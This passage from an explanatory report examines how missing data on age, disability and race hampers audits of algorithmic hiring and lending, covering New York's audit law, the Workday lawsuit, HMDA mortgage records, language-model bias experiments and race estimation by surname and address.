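Suppose a city did require an impact ratio for disability. An employer gives 1,000 applicants a timed online test, and 50 of them disclose a disability. Of the other 950, 380 pass (40%), and of the 50, 19 pass (38%), so the impact ratio is 0.95. But three of the 50 are blind, and all three failed because the test does not work with screen-reading software. The ratio doesn't reveal this because the other 47 passed at a rate of about 40%. An auditor could calculate a separate ratio for blind applicants, but they are only 0.3% of the applicants, and New York lets auditors omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

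The harm may also be a missing accommodation, such as extra time or a different format. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. It also restricts selection criteria that screen out even one person because of a disability, so a violation may not show up in any group average. To find a violation, an investigator would want to know who asked for an accommodation, what the employer did and how long it took.

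The notice that New York employers must give candidates includes instructions for requesting an alternative, if the employer offers one to meet its duties under disability law. But the audits do not count requests or refusals. Even a full count would miss applicants who never realised they needed to ask, such as a person with a speech impairment who never saw their low score on a recorded interview.

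### Lobbying over New York's law

The best evidence on how politics shaped the law comes from *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). The team interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists, and analysed the 46 comments DCWP received in its last consultation in January 2023. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves. The team found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions and more control over audits. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that large employers had also pressed for a weaker definition of a covered tool.

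Much of the argument was about the phrase "substantially assist". Civil society groups wanted to remove it because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep it, and it stayed. DCWP published the submissions as *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). In them, Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, objected that the revised draft still covered tools used to "overrule" human conclusions but no longer covered those used to "modify" them. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the law to apply only where employers relied on a tool's output alone. DCWP kept the narrower wording that the law firm opposed, but did not narrow the law as far as the Chamber asked.

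The 2023 lobbying comments came too late to be the original reason the audits omit age and disability, because the city council had already tied the audits to the EEO-1 categories in the 2021 law. Companies may have lobbied the council before then. Groves and colleagues note the omission but don't attribute it to lobbying, although Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis that does.

One comment, from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, did offer a reason based on data. The Forum wrote that "fairly accurate approximations of race and gender" were easily accessible, whereas disability, sexual orientation and religion were hard to approximate and people might not want to disclose them. It did not mention age. This is a weak justification for New York's choice of traits, because DCWP does not let auditors use approximations even for race. A more important difference is that many employers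 already asked applicants about race and sex.

The data explanation is stronger for disability. A council that wanted to include it would have needed employers to ask applicants about their disabilities, which federal law allows only in limited circumstances. That restriction was itself a political decision, but lawmakers made it to protect disabled applicants, long before hiring software existed.

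A shortage of data does much less to explain why the audits leave out age, because the council could have told employers to ask for an age band on the same voluntary form as race. Inertia probably played a part, but the available evidence does not show whether the council considered adding age.

Adding a category would not have guaranteed good data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a client with no data on applicants' gender had assumed a 50/50 split because about half the national population is female. Another said some clients did not collect ethnicity or gender data and concluded that their tools therefore could not be biased.

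### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known attempt to prove age bias in hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, according to the legal blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. He applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools, received no offers, and sued in February 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported him early in the case, citing guidance on software and adverse impact that it later deleted.

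In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Mobley had no statistics on other applicants. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, the judge relied on the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and on his allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

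The age claim then moved ahead of the others. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed it to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one lawsuit. The proposed collective covered people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that plaintiffs need only plausible allegations at this stage. The age claim could therefore get this far without any data on age. The order also explains that the only consequence is a notice inviting others to join. After the parties exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge examines the evidence more strictly.

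The plaintiffs looked for such data in several places.

- **Workday's bias tests.** They asked for the group membership of people in the data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this in a discovery order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). A year later, it refused them Workday's bias-testing data as well. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but that did not waive the privilege.
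- **Employers' applicant records.** The court held that Workday did not control these, because its contract makes each customer the owner of its own content, as the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) reports. Some customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to get the data from Workday.
- **Workday's own compliance data.** Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the court ordered it to hand over its EEO-1 reports and its documents from the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees federal contractors. The court considered them relevant to whether Workday knew of possible demographic disparities.

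The EEO-1 reports will not help much with the age claim because they don't record age or rejected applicants. The contractor documents could be more useful for the disability claim if they include counts of applicants who disclosed a disability on the voluntary form.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because it was missing from the data the plaintiffs had obtained, and that the expert had declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored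 the vast majority of those who joined. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is due on March 9, 2027.

Workday also argued that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people joined the lawsuit after failing to get jobs. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' selection rates at employers with and without the features, but that requires the missing age data, including the ages of successful applicants.

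Counting rejections cannot replace that comparison. According to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. With about one offer for every 13 applications, millions of older applicants would still be rejected even if the tool were perfectly fair.

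In June 2026, the court let the plaintiffs add allegations of proxy discrimination to support their disability claim, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. An employment gap, for example, could be a proxy for illness even if the software has no health data.

### Experiments with matched résumés

Researchers can also get around the missing records by inventing applicants. They write two résumés that differ only in a sign of age or disability, submit both to a language model, and compare its ratings or rankings. If a difference persists over many such comparisons, it must come from that sign.

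Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested disability this way in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They made six versions of one CV, each adding a scholarship, an award, a panel appearance and a student group membership related to disability. One version referred to disability in general, and the others to specific conditions such as deafness, autism and depression. GPT-4 then ranked each version against the original CV ten times for a research job. Because the additions were achievements, an unbiased model should have ranked the enhanced CV first at least about half the time. GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. When the researchers gave the model instructions about disability bias, the number rose to 37, though there was little or no improvement for autism and depression.

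GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures do not describe current models. The study's 60 trials were also repeated judgments of one person's CV for one job advertisement, not of 60 applicants. The study is good evidence that a widely used model could penalise a sign of disability, but it cannot be used to estimate how often disabled people lost jobs as a result.

Age is harder to isolate. If researchers change only the graduation year, the older applicant's résumé leaves decades unaccounted for, and if they fill those decades with work, the applicant has more experience. Either way, the model may be responding to something other than age. In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write and rate tens of thousands of résumés for 54 occupations. It portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, and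 gave older men higher ratings. The résumés differed in content, so this was not a matched comparison, but it suggests that an audit should examine age and sex together, since an average for everyone over 40 could hide different treatment of older women and older men.

Even an experiment with perfectly matched résumés on a general-purpose chatbot would reveal little about Workday's products. One product, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates how well they match, on a scale that includes "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Employers can switch it off or ignore it. Researchers with access to the product could send it matched résumés and measure any difference in its ratings. To find out whether the difference kept anyone from getting an interview, they would also need employers' records of what happened after the ratings.

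### State rules on automated hiring

Several states now regulate automated hiring, but their main new rules would not supply the missing data on age and disability. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. These records could help applicants like those in the Workday case prove that software had scored them. But the rule doesn't require employers to ask applicants about age or disability, so the scores may still not be linked to applicants' ages.

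Since 2022, Illinois has required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants who advance to in-person interviews and of those who do not. The rule applies to employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to interview in person. Lawmakers were willing to demand new data, including data on rejected applicants, but they chose a familiar trait and left out age and disability, even though automated analysis of faces and voices poses obvious risks for some disabled people.

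A broader Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, prohibits uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect on any protected group, and requires employers to tell employees when they use it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the state's draft rules called for much more detailed notices, but that the state had postponed the rules as of June 2026.

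From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose a hiring tool's purpose, the personal data it analyses and the sources of that data, but it does not require bias audits. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a separate provision, in force since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from using automation as a defence against discrimination claims. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing. This gives employers a reason to collect age data and test for age bias voluntarily, and to disclose the results if they are good. An employer with bad results would have more reason to keep its testing under attorney-client privilege, as Workday did.

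## Mortgage lending, where applicants' race is recorded

Most American mortgages have the kind of applicant data that the Workday plaintiffs lack. Under HMDA, lenders report their decision on each application, along with the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, age and income. *NCRC Mortgage Market Analysis* (Richardson, 2024) reports almost 11.5 million records for 2023, covering about 88% of the market. Richardson directs research at the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), a fair-lending group.

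Anyone can download the public records and compare a lender's denial rates for Black and white applicants. Lenders and researchers have argued for more than thirty years about what such comparisons prove, mainly because the public records have never included credit scores.

### How HMDA grew

Congress passed HMDA in response to redlining, the practice of refusing loans in neighbourhoods where people of colour lived. Campaigners could use the original geographic data to show that a bank lent little in a neighbourhood, but not whether anyone there had applied.

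Lenders started recording race under Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board amended in 1977 to make them ask home-loan applicants about race or national origin, sex, age and marital status, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Government Monitoring Information Requirements Under the HMDA and the ECOA*. Regulation B did not require lenders to compile or report the answers, so for more than a decade the information stayed in individual loan files, where the public could not use it. In 1989, Congress added applicants' race, sex and income to the data lenders had to report under HMDA.

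Each later addition allowed outsiders to test a new claim.

| What lenders began to report | What outsiders could then test | What they still could not test |
|---|---|---|
| Location of loans (1975 law) | Whether a lender made few loans in a neighbourhood | Whether residents had applied |
| Applicants' race, sex and income, and the lender's decision (1989 amendment) | Whether a lender denied Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes | Whether those applicants had similar debts and credit histories |
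| Prices of high-cost loans (from 2004) | Whether minority borrowers got expensive loans more often | Differences in price among ordinary loans |
| Interest rates, fees, debts, age and detailed ethnicity (from 2018) | Whether gaps remain among applicants with similar debts and deposits | Whether those applicants had similar credit scores |

The detailed ethnic categories revealed disparities among Asian borrowers that the broader category had hidden. As a group, Asian borrowers have high incomes and buy expensive homes. But once applicants could identify themselves as Filipino or Vietnamese, NCRC and the CFPB found that these groups often had denials and loan costs similar to those of Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2023, more than 80% of Asian applicants chose a specific group, although some commenters had warned that longer questions would burden lenders and deter applicants. Black applicants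 still have a single category, so researchers cannot use the data to compare recent African immigrants with the descendants of people enslaved in the United States.

### The Boston Federal Reserve study

The first national data on applicants' race, for 1990, showed large racial gaps in denial rates. Lenders replied that the data omitted applicants' credit histories and debts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information, and Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) published the results in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*.

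In the Boston area, lenders had denied 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants, a gap of 18 percentage points. The researchers asked lenders for 38 more variables from the loan files, including credit history, debts and employment. Adjusting for these reduced the gap to about 8 points. Lenders would have denied about 20% of white applicants with the same finances as the minority applicants, compared with the 28% of minority applicants they did deny.

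Suppose a lender denies 30% of applicants with low credit scores and 5% of those with high scores, whatever their race. If 20% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants have low scores, the lender will deny 10% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. Adjusting for credit scores removes this 10-point gap, because the lender treats people with the same score identically. But the score itself may still be an unfair criterion, since earlier discrimination may have lowered some people's scores.

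The economist Gary Becker objected that the Boston researchers should have looked at defaults. He argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who got loans should default less often than white borrowers. HMDA data cannot be used for this test because lenders do not report repayment. The test is also weak because it depends on comparing borrowers who only just qualified, and default figures usually average over all borrowers.

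American courts have a similar difficulty with raw HMDA figures. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants, and that HMDA data alone can neither prove nor disprove discrimination. Even so, Taylor (2011), in *Proving Racial Discrimination and Monitoring Fair Lending Compliance*, reports that regulators use the data to pick out lenders with large disparities for investigation, and that plaintiffs have used them to support lawsuits.

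### What the public can and cannot see

Lenders now report 48 data points on each application, although some smaller lenders may omit some of them, according to the CFPB's *Summary of 2023 data on mortgage lending*. The agency alters the records before publication to protect applicants' privacy.

- **Published:** the decision and any reasons for denial, the type and purpose of the loan, the interest rate and fees, the census tract, the lender's identity, and the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income.
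- **Published less precisely:** age, the loan amount, the property's value, and most debt-to-income ratios, which compare monthly debt payments with income.
- **Withheld:** the credit score, the exact address, the dates of the application and decision, the loan's unique identifier, and the result from any automated underwriting system.

An automated underwriting system is software that assesses an application's risk and eligibility. The best known belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The public records show which system a lender used, but not what it recommended. An outside auditor therefore cannot tell whether a lender's denial followed the software's recommendation or came from a loan officer who overruled it.

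The privacy concern is reasonable. If credit scores were published with the loan data, someone could match them to other public records, such as property records, and learn a neighbour's score. Regulators have the full data, so giving approved researchers access under confidentiality rules would address much of this problem without publishing the scores.

### The Markup's analysis and the missing credit scores

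In 2021, Martinez and Kirchner of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*. They analysed more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which the government does not insure or guarantee. The public HMDA data now included debt-to-income ratios, so they could account for these where earlier analysts could not.

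After holding 17 factors constant, they found that lenders were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 40% for Latino applicants. These are relative differences, so if a lender denied 5% of white applicants, an 80% higher rate would be 9%.

The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores and government-backed loans. The objection about credit scores is serious, as the Boston study showed, but the journalists could not have included the scores because the CFPB does not publish them. The published data also omit the software's recommendations, so the results do not isolate the effect of algorithms.

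Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, economists in the Federal Reserve System, could use the confidential fields. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), they found that credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, which they attributed at least partly to risks they could not observe directly. This is good evidence that the public data overstate how often lenders treat similar applicants differently.

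It is much weaker evidence that the software is fair. The researchers checked whether lenders had departed from the systems' recommendations. The systems do not consider race, but they approved minority applicants less often. Testing whether they gave too much weight to factors that are more common among minority applicants would require data on repayment as well as race.

Researchers have since used The Markup's data to study complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) tests whether a system that collects individual reports could identify groups that lenders often deny despite healthy debt-to-income ratios. The researchers used applications made to three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by combinations of race, sex and age. They could compare their method's results with the recorded denials.

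### Whether algorithms charge minority borrowers more

A lender that approves every applicant can still charge some borrowers more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues looked for such differences in pricing in their paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, circulated in 2019 and published in revised form in 2022. HMDA data did not yet include interest rates for most of the loans they studied, so they matched its records on race to commercial data on rates and credit scores.

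The researchers dealt with unobserved risk by using loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had guaranteed. The companies bear the cost if the borrower defaults, and charge the lender a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. If two borrowers are in the same fee band, credit risk gives the lender little reason to charge them different rates.

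In the 2019 version, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest than comparable borrowers on home-purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference on a $300,000 home-purchase loan is about $240 a year. Online lenders that relied on algorithms had gaps about 40% smaller than lenders that dealt with borrowers face to face.

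That comparison looked less favourable to algorithms in the 2022 version. Online lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The researchers suggested that lenders might be charging more where borrowers had fewer alternatives or were less likely to shop around, which an algorithm can do without using race.

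Discount points, an upfront fee that borrowers can pay for a lower interest rate, were also missing from HMDA data until 2018. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Bhutta and Hizmo studied federally insured loans and found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same combinations of points and rates, but the two groups chose differently. Analysts can now use HMDA data to compare the whole price, but many simpler comparisons still use the interest rate alone.

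### Experiments with language models

Lenders have started to use software agents built on language models to help loan officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have tested such models for racial bias, mostly by adapting the matched-résumé method to loan applications.

The first prominent experiment to use HMDA data directly was *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, first circulated in 2024. Bowen, Price and colleagues took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 data and made 6,000 versions with different races and credit scores. They invented the scores because the public data don't include them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended denial more often for Black applicants, who needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals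 and reduced the gap in interest rates. The model is now obsolete, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models by having them set mortgage rates for applicants whose race was stated. When given little financial information, three of the models produced racial gaps of at least 13.1 basis points, the unadjusted gap that Popick (2022) found in actual lending. With added details such as the loan amount and its ratio to the property's value, the gaps generally shrank, but four of the five models still had larger gaps than Popick found after similar adjustments.

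Stating the applicant's race resembles a real risk, though it may seem artificial. The standard American mortgage application includes a section on race, ethnicity and sex, as NCRC (2026) explains in a letter defending HMDA. If a lender gave a language model the whole form, the model could use this information, which the lender collected so that discrimination could be detected. The lender can prevent this by removing the section before the model reads the application, but must keep the data for its own checks and for HMDA.

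The applicant's name remains after the section is removed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested models on 1,500 pairs of invented applications that had the same finances but different names, drawn from 15 associated with Black people and 15 with white people. The researchers examined the models' internal workings as well as their decisions. As the title suggests, a model may make even-handed decisions while its internal processing is biased. HMDA data could not be used to find such a bias unless it affected decisions. One limitation is that the researchers drew incomes from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million at random, which can produce combinations few lenders would ever see.

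Toles and colleagues tested a wider range of loan officers' work. The best model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed items, and calibrating the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6%. They also found that models were systematically biased toward perceiving applicants with non-English names as foreign. HMDA has no field for whether an applicant seems foreign. An analyst could use its data to compare, say, Vietnamese and white applicants, but could not separate the effect of a name from other differences between the groups.

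These experiments do not establish what happened to real applicants, and the HMDA records reveal little about it either. The rule on automated underwriting covers systems developed by organisations that package, insure or guarantee mortgages, so a lender that uses its own language model to check documents or draft a recommendation will generally have no place to report it.

### People and loans missing from the data

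People who ask about a mortgage but never apply do not appear in HMDA, though the location data can indirectly indicate a problem. If a bank receives far fewer applications from Black neighbourhoods than its competitors do, its staff may be discouraging people, or its advertising may not be reaching them. An investigator would need advertising records, or testers posing as borrowers, to tell which. As in recruitment, software that chooses who sees an advertisement could exclude people without the exclusion appearing in the records.

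The data also stop soon after the lender's decision, so they do not include late payments, requests for lower payments or foreclosures. If a company used a model to decide which struggling borrowers to help, no one could use HMDA data to check whether it helped white borrowers more often.

Even among recorded loans, race is sometimes missing, for example when an online applicant declines to give it. If an applicant declines in a bank branch, the lender must record race from appearance or surname, so some entries are a loan officer's guess.

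del Castillo (2024), in *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans*, reports that more than 12% of borrowers do not volunteer the information and that 90% of loans sold to third parties have lost it. Both figures come from Richardson's report of October 2024 and describe lending in 2023. The precise share of loans without demographic data was 12.2%, down from 14.5% in 2021. For 2024, NCRC (2025) had such data on about 4.7 million of 5.3 million loans, which leaves roughly 11% without it. NCRC says that the number of such loans is growing, but these shares suggest a modest improvement.

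Richardson excludes loans to borrowers of unknown race when calculating each group's share of lending, which puts the Hispanic share at 13.9% of loans in 2023. The true share could be anywhere from 12.2%, if none of the excluded borrowers were Hispanic, to 24.4%, if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely. Borrowers who withheld their race tended to be richer and to take out larger loans, so excluding them could bias the result in either direction.

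When one lender sells a mortgage to another, both may report it, and the rules let the buyer omit the borrower's race and income. Richardson found that over 90% of the buyers' records lacked demographic data. NCRC says that some buyers spend staff time deleting information the first lender had collected. Richardson told del Castillo that Citibank had pioneered the practice and that seven of the ten largest buyers used it. Citi declined to comment.

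When a buyer leaves a borrower's race blank, the original lender may still have reported it in HMDA. Of the 1.4 million purchased loans in 2023, up to 863,743 could match sales that other lenders had reported. More than 500,000 appeared only in buyers' records. Outsiders cannot reliably confirm the possible matches because the CFPB withholds the loan identifier. Regulators have the identifier and could recover some of the missing information, but the remaining gap would close only if buyers reported the race of the other borrowers.

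### Changes to HMDA in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies have made only small changes to mortgage reporting since the start of 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, abolished its separate home-loan data rule in March 2026. The OCC's *Rescission of 12 CFR 27, ‘Fair Housing Home Loan Data System’* (2026) describes that rule as obsolete and largely duplicative. HMDA reporting continues, and the CFPB has sought to renew its authority to collect the data. According to the FFIEC (2026), a council of federal financial regulators, 4,782 institutions reported for 2025, down from 4,908 the year before.

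A larger change is possible because President Trump ordered the CFPB on March 13, 2026, to consider exempting more small banks, excluding "inquiries" from HMDA and strengthening privacy. The White House's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* presents these steps as a way to reduce costs and bring community banks back into mortgage lending. The CFPB does not appear to have proposed the amendments by early December 2026.

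The instruction on inquiries is puzzling because lenders do not have to report them now. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) suggests that the order may target requests for preapproval, some of which are reportable. If the CFPB stopped requiring lenders to report those requests, the data would no longer include people turned away at that stage.

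The cost argument is strongest for small lenders. NCRC cites a CFPB estimate that reporting cost large lenders 47 cents per application in 2018 and small lenders $42. It also calculates that exempting lenders with fewer than 50 loans would remove a quarter of the institutions that report, and that a threshold of 200 would remove almost half. These thresholds are based on loan counts, whereas the president's order refers to a bank's assets. The share of institutions removed also overstates the loss to national statistics, because small lenders handle few applications each. But someone investigating an exempted local bank would have none of this data for it.

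HMDA's resilience gives some support to both accounts of what shapes oversight. Lenders have built the required fields into their software and application forms, which makes the fields cheaper to keep. Congress also wrote the field for applicants' race into the statute, so the CFPB cannot abolish it the way the EEOC proposes to abolish the EEO-1. A federal judge has already ruled against a 2020 CFPB attempt to exempt more lenders, reasoning that the law exists to check individual lenders' compliance.

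The CFPB has dropped its disparate-impact test, and it is hard to tell whether lenders still use HMDA records to check their models for racial gaps, because HMDA does not require them to report their own testing.

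## Credit cards, car loans and small-business loans, where race is mostly not recorded

Mortgage lenders must ask applicants their race, but Regulation B forbids most other lenders from asking. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the ban in the 1970s, when loan officers decided applications largely on their own judgment. The Board reasoned that a lender who does not know an applicant's race cannot discriminate on it. The protection was never complete, since a loan officer who meets an applicant can usually guess their race.

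The Board considered lifting the ban several times. It declined in 2003, arguing that lenders would misuse the data, but Kumar and colleagues report that many members of Congress, consumer advocates and researchers were unconvinced. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that mandatory collection could help regulators and researchers but might be costly or difficult for lenders. The CFPB kept the ban when it rewrote other parts of Regulation B in April 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group whose lawyers are helping to challenge the new rule in court.

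Lenders may still ask about race in a voluntary self-test, but few do. Rebecca Slaughter, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and her co-authors suggested that lenders feared the data would support claims that their decisions were biased.

### What a model can infer without asking

A machine-learning model can treat people differently because of race without a race field and without anyone intending it. The argument for the ban assumes that a lender has to know an applicant's race to do this. Suppose people in a mostly Black neighbourhood miss payments slightly more often because they have less in savings. A model that uses addresses, or shopping habits that differ by neighbourhood, may give lower scores to everyone who lives there, including people who have never missed a payment. The ban then does little to prevent the harm, and makes it harder to detect, because a lender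 that hasn't recorded which applicants are Black can't tell how much the model affects them as a group.

Taxation provides good evidence of this. The Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless estimated that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

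The best-known dispute in lending was about Upstart, an online lender whose model used applicants' education. In 2017, the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter", a statement that it did not plan to take enforcement action over the model. Advocacy groups objected that some of the data could disadvantage borrowers of colour, and that the CFPB had not tried to replicate the company's fairness analysis.

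A model that can infer race may still be fairer than the people it replaces. Lenders argue that credit scores gave minority applicants more access to loans than other methods did, and Kumar and colleagues find this argument credible. The Federal Reserve's 2007 study also concluded that the credit characteristics behind the scores did not act as proxies for race, though Kumar and colleagues question its definition of a proxy.

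### The case for keeping the ban

A lender that records race could misuse it by training a marketing model on the data and aiming expensive loans at groups it expects to have few alternatives. Lawyers call this reverse redlining, and it is illegal if intentional, but borrowers would first have to discover it. Card issuers already know where their customers shop, travel and seek medical care, so adding race would make a data breach more harmful. Customers might also reasonably doubt a promise that nobody will use their answers about race to make lending decisions.

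The question can also create legal trouble for an honest lender. According to the CFPB's April rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a lender that asks about marital status or age in an application when the law doesn't allow it creates direct evidence that it may have considered a forbidden trait.

Supporters of collection can answer some of these objections by keeping the data separate from lending decisions. The CFPB's 2023 rule on small-business loans, for example, included provisions to shield some demographic data from the staff who decide on applications. A regulator could go further and link the data itself without giving it to lenders, as the Federal Reserve did in 2007 when it joined Social Security records to credit files. This would avoid most of the risk of misuse by lenders and could reveal gaps across the industry. But a lender couldn't use such a study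 to test a new model before releasing it, and would still need either its applicants' answers or an estimate.

### Estimating race from surname and address

The usual estimate in the United States comes from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at RAND, a research institute, developed for health care. It combines two sets of census figures: the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and where members of each racial group live. The formula is

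P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two terms for each group, then divides each product by their total so the probabilities add up to 1.

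Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each surname share by the relative likelihood of living there gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. Dividing 1.6 by the total of 2.2 gives a probability of about 73% that the applicant is Black.

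"Four times as likely" means that the share of all Black Americans who live in the neighbourhood is four times the share of all white Americans who do. Because white Americans outnumber Black Americans by about five to one, the neighbourhood would have roughly four Black residents for every five white ones, not four for every one.

Multiplying the two terms assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each group. The assumption is wrong when, for example, recent immigrants who share a set of surnames settle in a few towns. The method also performs poorly for Native Americans and people of more than one race.

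### When estimates exaggerate a gap and when they hide it

An auditor with a probability for each applicant still has to choose how to use it, and this choice can change the result more than errors about individuals do. Suppose a card issuer receives 1,000 applications from each of three neighbourhoods. One is 90% Black and 10% white, one is evenly divided, and one is 10% Black and 90% white. To keep the example simple, the auditor uses only the neighbourhood, so each applicant's probability of being Black is 90%, 50% or 10%. The auditor could then do one of three things:

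- **Use a cut-off.** Count people as Black or white if the probability is at least 80%, and leave out the rest.
- **Use weights.** Count someone with a 90% probability as nine-tenths of a Black applicant and one-tenth of a white one.
- **Use a regression.** Measure how the approval rate changes as the probability rises, and extend that line from 0% to 100%.

One hypothetical issuer approves 50%, 65% and 80% of applicants in the three neighbourhoods, regardless of race. Another ignores neighbourhood but approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. The table gives the gap between white and Black approval rates in percentage points.

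| Issuer | True gap | Cut-off | Weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by neighbourhood | 16 | 30 | 16 | 37.5 |
| Decides by race | 20 | 16 | 8.5 | 20 |

The cut-off nearly doubles the first issuer's measured gap because it compares only the two most segregated neighbourhoods. Using weights gives the correct gap for that issuer but misses more than half of the gap at the second, which treats people in the same neighbourhood differently because of race.

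In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues explained the errors of the first two methods. They showed that the error from weighting depends on whether outcomes still differ by race among people with the same estimated probability. If white people do better than Black people with the same surname and address, weighting understates the gap. They also tested both methods on mortgage applications, using location as the proxy for race. Cut-offs generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that varied greatly with the cut-off chosen, and weighting tended to understate it.

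Newer research offers ways to bound or reduce the error. Elzayn and colleagues showed that, under conditions that are often plausible, the true gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates, as it does in both rows of the table, so they reported a range for tax audits. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, first circulated in 2023, proposed a correction that assumes a surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. In a test on North Carolina voters, whose registration records include race, it reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is riskier for lending, because a loan officer or a language model may react to the name itself.

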